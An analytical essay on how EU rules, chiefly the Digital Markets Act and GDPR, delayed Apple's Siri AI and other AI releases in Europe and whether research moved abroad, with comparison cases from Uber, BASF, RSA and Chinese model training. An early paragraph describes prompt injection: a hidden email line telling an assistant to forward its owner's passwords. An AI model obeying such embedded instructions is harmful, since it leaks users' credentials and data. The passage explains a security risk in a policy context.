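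Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told the French site Numerama that Siri AI, the new assistant, builds an index of the user's communications and data that it can search by meaning. He said that a third party with the same access could read all of a user's messages, delete photos and act inside apps without the user's knowledge or consent. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes the interview.

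Someone could also hijack an assistant with such access. An attacker could hide a line in an email telling the assistant to forward its owner's passwords, and the assistant may treat that line as an instruction from its owner. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) points to security research in which hijacked AI systems leaked personal data and permanently altered files. Siri AI also reads emails from strangers, so it faces the same danger as rival assistants. Apple's argument therefore depends on its being able to vouch for its own safeguards but not for those of every other company. Its safeguards include processing data on the device or on specially designed servers.

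The competition problem is just as real, because an assistant that can use every app on the phone is far more useful than one that can only answer questions. If Apple's assistant were the only one with that ability, few iPhone owners would have reason to choose another, even one with a better model.

### Apple Intelligence in 2024 and Live Translation in 2025

In June 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for tasks such as rewriting text and summarising notifications. Later that month it said that "regulatory uncertainties" about the DMA would probably delay the tools in the EU. *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that Apple told the Wall Street Journal its obligations under the DMA "could force us to compromise the integrity of our products".

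*Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) recounts that the tools reached US users in late October 2024 and European iPhones in April 2025. European Mac owners could use them from October if they set their computers to US English. The DMA's text did not change during those five months, so Apple must have found a way to launch under the law it had called a threat to its products.

The 2024 tools were easier to fit within the DMA than a full assistant would have been. Apple had also promised a Siri that could draw on personal data and act inside apps, but it could not get it to work reliably and postponed it worldwide in March 2025. European regulation does not appear to have contributed to that delay.

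Apple released Live Translation, which translates conversations for people wearing AirPods, outside the EU in September 2025. Apple said the DMA required it to make certain features work with other companies' products before offering them to its own customers, so it might have to let other manufacturers' headphones use Live Translation. The iPhone processes conversations on the device, and Apple cannot listen to them. Apple said its engineers needed time to make sure other companies couldn't either. It released the feature in the EU in December 2025, about three months after the initial release.

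In the same statement, Apple listed features for which it had found no acceptable solution. One was iPhone Mirroring, which lets people see and control their phone from a Mac. Apple said it could not open this to other companies' computers without putting all the data on the phone at risk. It had also held back two Maps functions that store the places a user has visited and the routes they prefer.

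The three-month wait for Live Translation is a poor guide to how long opening Siri AI should take. Live Translation handles one conversation at a time. Siri AI can search a user's data and operate the apps, so it is closer to iPhone Mirroring, which exposes the whole phone.

### The announcement of Siri AI

On 8 June 2026, Apple presented Siri AI and said it would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software. Google's Gemini models had helped to train it, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). EU users would still get Siri AI on the Mac and the Vision Pro. Mayo (2026) noted in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* that those two devices are not subject to the same gatekeeper requirements.

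| Operating system | Has the Commission designated it? | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 (iPhone) | Yes, in September 2023 | Withheld |
| iPadOS 27 (iPad) | Yes, in April 2024 | Withheld |
| macOS 27 (Mac) | No | Available |
| visionOS 27 (Vision Pro) | No | Available |
| watchOS 27 (Apple Watch) | No | Withheld, because it needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI |

The restriction also prevents developers in the EU from testing or using the new Siri features for their iPhone, iPad and Watch apps. A company in Lisbon that makes a travel app, for example, cannot prepare it for Siri AI on the iPhone, even for its American customers. Meta's Llama licence similarly disadvantaged European developers.

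### The Trusted System Agent and the Commission's answer

Apple said it had offered the Commission the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. A rival assistant would presumably have to send its requests to Apple's software, which would check them before releasing a message or operating an app. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing the intermediary gradually over 18 months. It said the Commission had rejected this plan and all its other proposals, and that regulators wanted Apple to give any assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device.

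Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, replied the next day that Apple alone had made the decision and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped it from launching new products in Europe. He said Apple had not looked for a compliant solution and had only asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). He compared the Commission to a police officer who cannot excuse a driver from the speed limit.

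He also disputed Apple's claim to be the side defending privacy. Il Sole 24 Ore quoted him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop interoperability solutions that met the EU's own "essential standards on privacy and security".

Much of what the two sides said is compatible. The DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI on iPhones if it gives other assistants equivalent access. Launching it without that access would probably break the law. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and in April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million over a different DMA duty concerning the App Store. Apple therefore had a legal reason not to launch Siri AI without offering equivalent access.

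The Commission also had little legal room to grant the 18 months. The DMA allows it to suspend a duty if compliance would threaten the economic viability of a gatekeeper's business in the EU, and to exempt a company on grounds of public health or public security. Apple's problem fits neither provision easily. The Commission could have delayed enforcing the duty, but Apple's competitors would have objected, and an assistant that people have used for 18 months is hard to displace.

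Whether Apple could have been ready remains in dispute. The interoperability duty had applied to iOS since March 2024, more than two years before Apple presented Siri AI, so Apple had time to design the assistant with outside access in mind. But the hijacking of AI assistants is a serious security problem, and mistakes on a phone full of private messages could do serious harm. Neither side appears to have published Apple's proposals in full, so outsiders cannot judge whether the intermediary would have given rivals equal access.

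### What the split between iPhones and Macs reveals

The split allows a cleaner comparison than the Bard or Llama cases because the company, the assistant and the territory are the same. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to the assistant on both Macs and phones, so neither law explains why Apple treated the two devices differently. Missing languages do not explain it either, since Aymeric reported in October that Siri AI was already answering in French on Macs sold in Europe.

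The pattern of Apple's withholding is consistent with designation under the DMA. Apple withheld Siri AI from both of the systems that the Commission had designated and offered it on the Mac and the Vision Pro, whose systems were not designated. It also withheld Siri AI from the Apple Watch, whose system was not designated, but only because the Watch depends on the iPhone. Apple made much the same division in 2024, when Apple Intelligence reached European Macs about five months before European iPhones.

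However, the designated systems, those on iPhones and iPads, also tightly restrict what apps can do, whereas Mac owners can install software from almost anywhere. Apple may have been willing to take risks on the Mac that it would not take on those devices. The Vision Pro makes this explanation less likely, because its system is about as restrictive as the iPad's, yet Apple offers Siri AI on it.

Pixel Envy treats the Mac as a weakness in Apple's privacy argument, since third-party AI assistants already run there and Apple launched Siri AI anyway. Apple can partly answer this because assistants on a Mac use whatever access the system ordinarily gives apps, and Apple has no duty to open Siri AI's index or controls to them. But Mac owners can already let another company's assistant read their files, so Apple evidently accepts some of the risk it described to the Commission.

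Popularity is harder to separate from designation, because the Commission designated the iPhone's operating system largely for its number of users. Those users' complaints would also put the most pressure on Brussels. In *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, Van Genabith (2026) reported that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman saw the delay as an attempt to influence the Commission. Aymeric summarised the same Bloomberg newsletter as suggesting that Apple had counted on frustrated customers to turn public opinion against the regulator, and that this strategy was slow to work.

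According to Pixel Envy, Apple told Numerama that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. That is hard to reconcile with Apple's public promise to keep working on a European launch, unless Apple expected the Commission to give way. MobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), a German news report, argued that Apple could have offered Europeans a version without some of the extras. It also suggested that Siri AI was unfinished and that the EU was convenient to blame. If Siri AI was unfinished, Apple would lose less by waiting, but that would not explain why Europeans could have it on a Mac and not on a phone.

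The comparison is therefore good evidence that Apple would have launched Siri AI on European iPhones if the DMA had not covered them. It is not evidence about Apple's motive, because Apple would have withheld the assistant from the iPhone and iPad and released it on the Mac whether it saw no safe way to comply or wanted to weaken the law.

Moving research, such as the work of its AI laboratory in Zurich, would not have changed Apple's duties under the DMA in either case. Apple also removed only one feature from two operating systems in 27 countries, and it went on selling the devices there. Few companies would move a laboratory to avoid a loss they can limit so precisely.

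### The position in December 2026

Siri AI came out on 14 September 2026, and nearly three months later Apple had still not announced a date for European iPhones. In June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively", but the tone soon improved. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson called it a "constructive exchange" and said work was continuing (MacRumors, 2026).

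The delay spread to hardware in October, when Apple unveiled HomeView, a tablet with a speaker for controlling the home, and said in the small print that it would not sell the device in the EU. Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, attributed this to HomeView's reliance on Siri AI. HomeView fits the division by operating system less neatly than the Mac does, because the Commission has not designated a system for home displays. It may depend on an iPhone, as the Apple Watch does, but Apple gave no reason in the small print.

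In a new sentence in the same small print, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. On 2 November mobiFlip relayed a second-hand report from an Apple event that the mood was more optimistic than this sentence suggested. Apple added more languages to Siri AI on 26 October and began selling HomeView on 13 November, but its list of announcements to that date does not include a launch of Siri AI on iPhones in Europe.

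Forecasts of an EU launch in spring 2027 are based on little more than precedent. Gurman's best case was a delay of about five months, the same as for Apple Intelligence. Schwuchow expected Siri AI to leave its public test phase in the spring and guessed that Apple would bring it to the EU then. Neither forecast relies on a known agreement with the Commission about access for rival assistants.

Apple has also withheld Siri AI in China, where the DMA does not apply. Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that Apple was still working through regulatory requirements there. The Chinese government can keep the service off the market until Siri AI passes China's security assessment for public generative AI services. Apple needs no such approval in the EU and could launch Siri AI on iPhones there once it was ready to give competitors the same access.

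## How often models were withheld from Europe, and where the research was done

Bard, the multimodal Llama models and Siri AI attracted attention partly because such cases are uncommon. To measure how uncommon they are, GovAI compared when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released 375 language models in the US, the EU and the UK. The study covers releases from June 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model, to May 2026.

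| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases that arrived late or never | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases that arrived late or never | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus on the web | None |

Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, so the combined rate for the other three must have been below 11% in the EU. Meta's figure may reflect only a few decisions, because a single licence clause kept every multimodal Llama model from European developers, and each of those models could count as a separate release.

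The 71-day wait was for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024 and went to the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. European companies could build on the model immediately, because Anthropic opened its API in the EU and the US at the same time. But people in the EU could not chat with Claude on its website until 14 May. By then they had been waiting ten months for any version of Claude, since Anthropic had opened the website to American and British users on 11 July 2023, as Markeviciute reported in *Consumer waiting game*. The study's figure is shorter because it covers only the period when Anthropic had the highest-ranked model.

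A wait of the same length would leave Europeans further behind today. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

### Why the releases were late

GovAI's researchers found 68 instances of a late or missing release. They almost certainly counted the EU and the UK separately, so a model that was late in both places appears twice. The rates for the two markets, 11% and 7% of 375 models, work out to about 41 and 26 models, which add up to roughly 68. If the 68 were all different models, hardly any could have been late in both places, which is implausible for two markets with such similar data protection law. On this reading, about 9% of the 750 possible releases (375 models in two markets) were late or missing.

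The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each instance. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, though they allowed that other factors may have contributed. They attributed nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The other three presumably did not fit clearly into either group. Even if all twelve of these instances were in the EU, regulation would still have been the main reason for about 29 of the 41 there. If the researchers' judgements are right, regulation therefore held back between 8% and 11% of releases in the EU.

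Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially for models trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video ran into more trouble than text models, which fits Meta's decision to offer Europeans only the text versions of Llama. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, contrasted this with the AI Act, which politicians and companies blame at least as often. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

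They attributed the gap between the EU and the UK to how regulators acted, since the laws are so alike. They thought EU authorities enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how those rules apply to language models. Meta also complained about the delay in clarifying the rules in 2024.

Judging causes from public sources is difficult because companies have reasons not to be fully candid. A company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame EU regulation, while one worried about a regulator may stay silent to avoid drawing attention to the problem. In Bard's case, the Irish regulator's intervention explains only the last four weeks of the delay, so anyone recording a single main cause must guess what caused the earlier part. The figure of 56 is therefore a reasonable estimate, but a few of the instances could easily belong under another cause.

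### Fewer delays by 2026

Delays became less common over the period, and the researchers found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that came late to the EU or the UK. The study suggests that the companies had changed from research organisations into commercial ones, with lawyers who could prepare a launch and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators had also clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

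That result depends on what counts as a release. Meta's Muse Spark presumably counts as released on time, although Meta launched the assistant that uses it in the US first and in other countries later.

In 2026 Europeans were more likely to miss out on models that were not on general sale anywhere. Under "trusted access" programmes, a developer offers a powerful model only to organisations it has approved, usually because the model could help attackers as well as defenders. The study treats these models separately from public releases and names GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind as examples. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reported that OpenAI had agreed to give the EU access to its model, while the EU still had no access to Anthropic's. Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and dozens of other European companies were already using OpenAI's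 model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU got access to Anthropic's strongest model too in September.

European rules do not explain why developers restrict such models in every country. GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now limit European access to the most capable models more than regulation does. They cite the US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

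### Products that the study does not count

The study counts language models, whereas people mostly use products built on them. A company can release a model in Europe on time and still hold back the search feature or phone assistant that uses it. Markeviciute found that major technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after the US, and gave these dates for two AI products:

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Wait |
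|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results | 14 May 2024 | Late March 2025 | About ten months |
| OpenAI's Sora, which makes videos from text and images | December 2024 | Late February 2025 | Two to three months |

Markeviciute said that regulation is one of the main causes of the delays, but not the cause of every one. Her list also includes Threads, Meta's rival to X, which reached the EU five months late, in December 2023. Threads is a social network, so at least some of these delays have little to do with AI.

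The study covers only language models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it leaves out the clearest cases of the Digital Markets Act keeping AI from Europeans, which involve Apple's phone features. The finding that data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays therefore holds for models but may not hold for AI products as a whole.

The study also ended too early to test the AI Act properly. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, three months after the last release in the dataset. On the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, checked whether developers had published the summaries of training data that the Act requires. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted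 20 as missing. Some developers had apparently put models on the European market without publishing the required summaries, which suggests that the Act was not yet deterring them from releasing there, though fines could change that.

The percentages also give every instance the same weight, whether a model was delayed by a week or withheld permanently, and whether it was a minor update or one that millions of people were waiting for.

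European rules were seldom strict enough to delay the launch of a language model. About nine releases in ten reached the EU on time, and the share was rising. Those who dismiss companies' threats to leave assume that the rules were a heavy burden, but the companies had little reason to leave. That they stayed is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that affected all their work.

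John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, asked policymakers to consider the risk of delays when they design AI rules, in a statement quoted in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. He was concerned with Europeans' access to models. The study did not cover where the companies developed them.

### Where the companies do their research

There is much less evidence about where AI research is done than about where models are released. Companies announce new offices, but they rarely publish how many researchers work in each city or announce when a team shrinks. There seems to be no dataset that tracks AI laboratories the way GovAI tracked models.

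All five companies whose products this history concerns have their headquarters in California and do much of their research there. These are some of their best-known AI research sites in Europe:

| Company and city | In the EU? | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, London | No | 2010, as an independent company |
| Meta, Paris | Yes | 2015 |
| Google, Zurich | No | 2016, for a machine learning research group |
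| Google, Paris | Yes | 2018 |
| OpenAI, London | No | 2023 |
| OpenAI, Zurich | No | 2024 |
| Anthropic, Zurich | No | 2025 |
| Apple, Zurich | No | Not announced, but in the press by 2024 |

Most of the research sites are outside the EU, so EU product rules gave the companies little reason to move a laboratory from San Francisco or London. European law had hardly affected most of the research that Google and OpenAI are said to have left in place when they responded to that law.

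### London and Zurich

London has gained AI research since companies began withholding products from the EU. Google DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Epoch AI classifies DeepMind as a British organisation, so its data list Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as a British model.

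In February 2026 OpenAI said London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It had about 30 researchers there at the time, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). They had contributed to GPT-5.2 and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and the company said its London staff would "own key components" of its research on frontier models (ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*). Later in the year OpenAI took its first permanent London office, with room for 544 people. It had around 200 staff in the city at that point, including those in sales, policy and customer support, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

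If a site with 30 researchers was about to become OpenAI's largest outside San Francisco, the company cannot have had much research in Europe to move elsewhere.

OpenAI said it chose London for its talent, universities and technology industry. Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026) quoted the British technology minister, Liz Kendall, who called the decision a "huge vote of confidence". OpenAI may have preferred a city outside the EU partly because of EU rules. It did not say so, but a company is unlikely to air complaints or compare London frankly with Paris or Berlin in an announcement that a government is celebrating. Its stated reasons are still plausible, because Britain has trained and employed large numbers of machine learning researchers since long before the AI Act.

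OpenAI's European headquarters is in Dublin, inside the EU, but its main European research site is in London. A week before it announced the permanent London office, OpenAI paused its main data centre project in Britain. Greenberg went further in *OpenAI Announces Permanent Office in London*, writing that the company had pulled out of its data centre plans there. A company's headquarters, researchers and computing power can therefore move separately, so an announcement about one is poor evidence about the others.

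Zurich is in Switzerland, which belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area. OpenAI announced an office there in December 2024, when it hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich team. Anthropic followed within months. Local expertise is enough to explain this cluster, since the city has a leading technical university and Google had employed machine learning researchers there for years. A wish to avoid EU rules would also fit the choice of Zurich, though locating there would not have exempted products sold in the EU.

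### Paris

A laboratory inside the EU provides a better test, because European regulators have authority over the research as well as the product. If researchers in Paris train a model on personal data, the GDPR can apply to the training even if the company never sells the model in Europe. The pressure is still modest, since the AI Act exempts most research. But if European rules were driving research away, we would expect companies to shrink their Paris laboratories soon after a dispute with regulators and expand the same work elsewhere.

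Google, by contrast, opened a new AI hub in Paris for about 300 researchers and engineers in February 2024, seven months after Bard reached the EU and two months after EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act. Google must have been planning the building well before then, so the opening shows only that neither the trouble over Bard nor the prospect of the AI Act was enough to make it abandon the project, not that it was indifferent to the new law.

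Of these companies, Meta has come closest to relocating research out of the EU, with its laboratory in Paris. It opened a Paris branch of FAIR, its fundamental AI research laboratory, in 2015. According to Fortune (2025), Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who founded FAIR, persuaded the company to open it. Sifted credits the Paris laboratory with creating Llama in 2023, so for a time Meta's most important language model came from the EU.

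An earlier Fortune article (2025) reported that more than half the researchers who wrote the original Llama paper left Meta within months of its publication. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-founded Mistral, now one of Europe's leading AI developers, in Paris that spring. These departures came about a year before Meta's dispute with regulators over training on Facebook and Instagram posts, so the dispute cannot have caused them. Lample and Lacroix also stayed in Paris, so the EU kept at least some of the researchers Meta lost.

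FAIR continued to decline. Former employees told Fortune that it was "dying a slow death" because Meta had prioritized teams with commercial goals. Some who stayed resented new internal checks on what they could publish (Heise's *FAIR*). In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs across FAIR and its product and infrastructure teams. It spared TBD Lab, a newer unit that develops its latest language models, and kept hiring for it (AP (2025)).

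At least 318 of those cuts were at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, according to R&D World. That is more than half of the total, and EU rules could hardly have been the reason for cutting jobs in the United States. People familiar with the matter described the AI division as bloated and said its teams were competing for computing power. Both are ordinary reasons for a reorganisation and aren't specific to France.

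Meta has replaced a model family that began in Paris with one it develops mainly in California. Regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of this apparent relocation, because the Paris team broke up before the conflict with regulators, and Meta then rebuilt its language model work around new managers and recruits. European law may have made Meta less inclined to rebuild in Paris, but Meta has not said so.

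The cuts in 2026 are harder to interpret. In April, Meta announced that it would lay off 10% of its staff worldwide, some 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. An internal memo described this as part of an effort to run the company more efficiently, according to *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026). In November, *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (La Lettre, 2026) reported that Meta's French subsidiary was completing a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave by agreement.

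Cutting a third of the French jobs is far more than the 10% cut worldwide, and could reasonably be evidence that regulation drives research away. But the 300 are Meta's whole French workforce, which will include people who sell advertising and deal with the government, and it is unclear how many of the 100, if any, are researchers. La Lettre reported the plan as a sequel to the worldwide cut, which was meant to free resources for the AI race. The case for relocation would be considerably stronger with evidence that the laboratory had lost most of its staff and that Meta had hired for the same projects in California or London.

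### New laboratories in the EU

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which works on "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves rather than to predict text. He told a conference that Paris was the right place for this research because Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised by generative models". He also cited the amount of talent in Europe. He chose Paris even though the AI Act was already in force.

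AMI Labs is a limited example, because LeCun planned it as a global organisation with researchers in several parts of the world, and he stayed in New York as executive chairman (Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*). The laboratory is also at the start of a long research programme, so it has few products that European rules could hold back. Mistral is stronger evidence against the view that the rules make Europe unworkable, because it has sold models from Paris since 2023.

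Markeviciute writes that European start-ups often cite the cost of complying with regulation as a reason to expand in the United States. She gives no figures, and American investors and customers would attract many of the same companies anyway. But her point weakens any argument that relies on laboratories staying open. If a company kept all 50 of its researchers in Paris and hired the next 500 in San Francisco, most of its research would take place outside the EU, even though nobody had moved and no laboratory had closed.

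## Four cases in which development did move

The rules that Google, Meta and Apple faced in Europe applied mainly to products. Companies have moved development work in response to other kinds of restrictions. Uber took its self-driving test cars out of California in 2016, and the German chemical company BASF began moving much of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012. The US security company RSA opened an Australian laboratory in 1999 to write encryption software that it could not export from home. More recently, Chinese AI developers have trained models in Southeast Asia because they cannot buy the best chips in China.

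### Uber's test cars in San Francisco

California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on its public roads. In December 2016, Uber started a pilot with self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, where it has its headquarters, without a permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told it to stop in a letter of 14 December, according to Reed's *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016). Uber carried on. It argued that the permit was only for cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, and it compared its cars to Teslas running Autopilot, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*.

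A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The official reason was that the state should never have issued them because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). The next morning Uber put the cars on trucks to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had offered his support. According to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*, the fleet left less than 24 hours after Uber announced that it was leaving the streets.

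California's rule had a place trigger, because it applied to anyone testing such a car on the state's roads. Moving the cars out of the state immediately ended Uber's duty to have a permit. Refusing to carry Californian passengers would not have ended it, since even an empty test car needs a permit.

Complying would also have been easy. The DMV said it could issue a permit in less than 72 hours once Uber completed an application, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Uber may have objected more to the permit's reporting requirement. Permit holders had to tell the state how often a human driver took over from the software, and The Register noted that Uber would not have to report any data from 2016 if it got a permit in the new year.

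The revocation clearly caused this move, or at least its timing. Uber was already testing cars in Pittsburgh and would probably have expanded eventually to a place like Phoenix, which has dry weather and wide roads. But it loaded its fleet onto trucks three days before Christmas, which a company would not normally do as part of a planned expansion.

Very little of Uber's development left California. Its self-driving engineers stayed where they were, mainly in Pittsburgh and San Francisco. In a statement quoted in *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* (Kokalitcheva, 2016), Uber spoke only of finding somewhere to "redeploy these cars" and said it remained committed to California. In March 2017, less than three months after leaving, Uber obtained the permit it had refused to apply for and resumed testing in San Francisco, at first with two cars.

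The Arizona operation nevertheless grew beyond its original 16 cars. By 2018 it employed about 300 people, most of them test drivers. In March of that year one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, near Phoenix. Ducey suspended the company's testing, and two months later Uber closed the operation.

### BASF's plant biotechnology business

On 16 January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology unit from Limburgerhof, in south-west Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It would also stop developing and selling genetically modified crops meant only for European farmers. The press release, as reproduced by the campaign site GMWatch, listed potatoes grown for industrial starch, potatoes resistant to late blight, and a wheat resistant to fungal disease.

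eFeedLink (2012), a trade news service, and Site Selection's *European Vacation* gave these numbers for the jobs affected:

| Site or region | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Limburgerhof, Germany | From 157 jobs to 11 |
| Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden | Both sites closed, 63 jobs cut |
| Europe as a whole | 140 jobs cut |
| Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh | 123 positions moved there over two years |

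The three sites that BASF closed or shrank lost 209 jobs, about 70 more than the total loss for Europe. BASF presumably moved those 70 or so jobs to other European sites, since it also said it would strengthen its research in Ghent and Berlin. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations* reported that the company was moving its biotechnology research to the US, which was only partly true. Peter Eckes, who ran the unit, said that BASF was not "pulling out of Europe completely".

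Eckes gave regulation as one of the reasons. In ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012), he said that neither the "socio-political climate" nor the "regulatory conditions" suggested that genetically modified plants could succeed commercially in Europe in the coming years. Stefan Marcinowski, a BASF board member, emphasized demand. The German broadcaster DW quoted him as saying that most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe did not accept the technology.

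Amflora, one of the starch potatoes, helps to separate the two explanations. The EU approved it for cultivation in 2010, after a procedure that lasted more than 13 years. BASF stopped selling it in Europe in 2012, although it still had legal permission to sell it there. If regulation had been the only obstacle, BASF would have had good reason to keep selling the one potato that had been approved.

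The long wait still matters, because any company planning its next potato had to expect a similar one. Public opinion also affected regulation, because the governments that voted on approvals answered to voters who disliked genetically modified food. BASF at first kept its pending applications open to preserve its options, but dropped them a year later. Weak demand was probably the main reason for the decision, and slow approvals made a poor market worse.

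BASF's crops remained subject to European law after the move to Raleigh, because the EU requires approval before anyone sells or plants a genetically modified crop in its territory, wherever it was developed. Field trials in the EU also need permission, so BASF could gain some freedom by running trials elsewhere. But Marcinowski's stated objection was to investing in products for a market that did not want them. In its report for 2015, BASF said the unit had its headquarters in Raleigh because it was close to its main markets in North and South America.

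### Encryption software written outside the United States

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys are harder to break because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. According to the news site Tech Monitor, US companies could not export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits except in special circumstances. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and by 1997 a network of university computers could try them all within hours. Americans could buy encryption with 128-bit keys at home, which have 2<sup>88</sup> times as many possible values.

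Many US companies responded by redesigning their products. Netscape, for example, offered its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and 40-bit encryption for everyone else. Foreign customers who wanted better protection could buy from foreign companies such as Baltimore Technologies of Ireland. Tech Monitor reported that Baltimore had benefited from the export ban.

RSA opened a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999 to compete for those customers by developing strong encryption there and selling it worldwide. RSA's law firm, WilmerHale, described setting up the subsidiary in cooperation with the US Commerce Department, which administered the export rules (*RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*). The department's one condition, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bellovin's *RSA's Australian deal* (1999), was that the product be made without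 US technology or personnel.

The condition shows that the rule covered more than shipments from American soil. RSA could not fly its Californian engineers to Brisbane and have them write the same code there, because the code would still have come from US personnel. It had to start with people and software already abroad, so it hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Brisbane programmers who had written a widely used free program for encrypting web traffic. RSA's American engineers and their code stayed in the US, so the move was closer to starting new research in another country than to relocating existing research.

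RSA might have wanted to hire the two programmers even without the export rules. A Wired article, which Choate (1999) forwarded to a mailing list in *RSA goes downunder*, said the company had opened the Australian office both to bypass those rules and to secure the programmers' talents. But according to the encyclopedia entry *RSA Data Security*, the company had already set up a Japanese subsidiary to make encryption chips that it could not export from the US. That similar arrangement makes it more likely that the export rules were the main reason for the Australian office.

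Some specialists doubted how much freedom RSA had gained. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency (NSA), advised taking the announcement with "a grain of salt", in a message that Vin, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, quoted at the time. Australia had its own export controls, though it applied them more leniently. Bellovin added that a recent international agreement on export controls might lead Australia to tighten its own.

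OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, is another common example of encryption work done outside the US. Theo de Raadt started the project in 1995 in Calgary, Canada, where he already lived, so nothing relocated. Canadian law let him export freely available software, including strong encryption. To avoid the US export rules, the project had people outside the United States write its encryption code, while American volunteers worked on other parts. The rules therefore kept American volunteers from contributing encryption code, but didn't make any of them leave the country.

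In January 2000 the US government relaxed its rules so that companies could export most strong encryption after a technical review, and programmers could publish encryption source code if they notified the government. RSA no longer needed its Australian laboratory for legal reasons, but kept it. By May 2006 the laboratory had more than doubled its staff, according to Scoop's *RSA Security Heralded "New Investment" Leader*. Computerworld's *Brisbane lab meets RSA's global market* reported that most of RSA's toolkits, the components that other companies build into their software, came from Australia, although demand for them was mainly in Europe and the US.

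The customers even included the NSA, which helped decide what encryption Americans could export. RSA Security (2006) announced that the agency had chosen software developed in Brisbane for a classified project. By then the laboratory had built up years of code and expertise, so closing it would have cost RSA far more than Uber paid to bring a few cars back to San Francisco.

### Chinese AI models trained in Southeast Asia

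Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but at first this did not stop Chinese companies from using the chips in other countries. Renting them abroad was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*.

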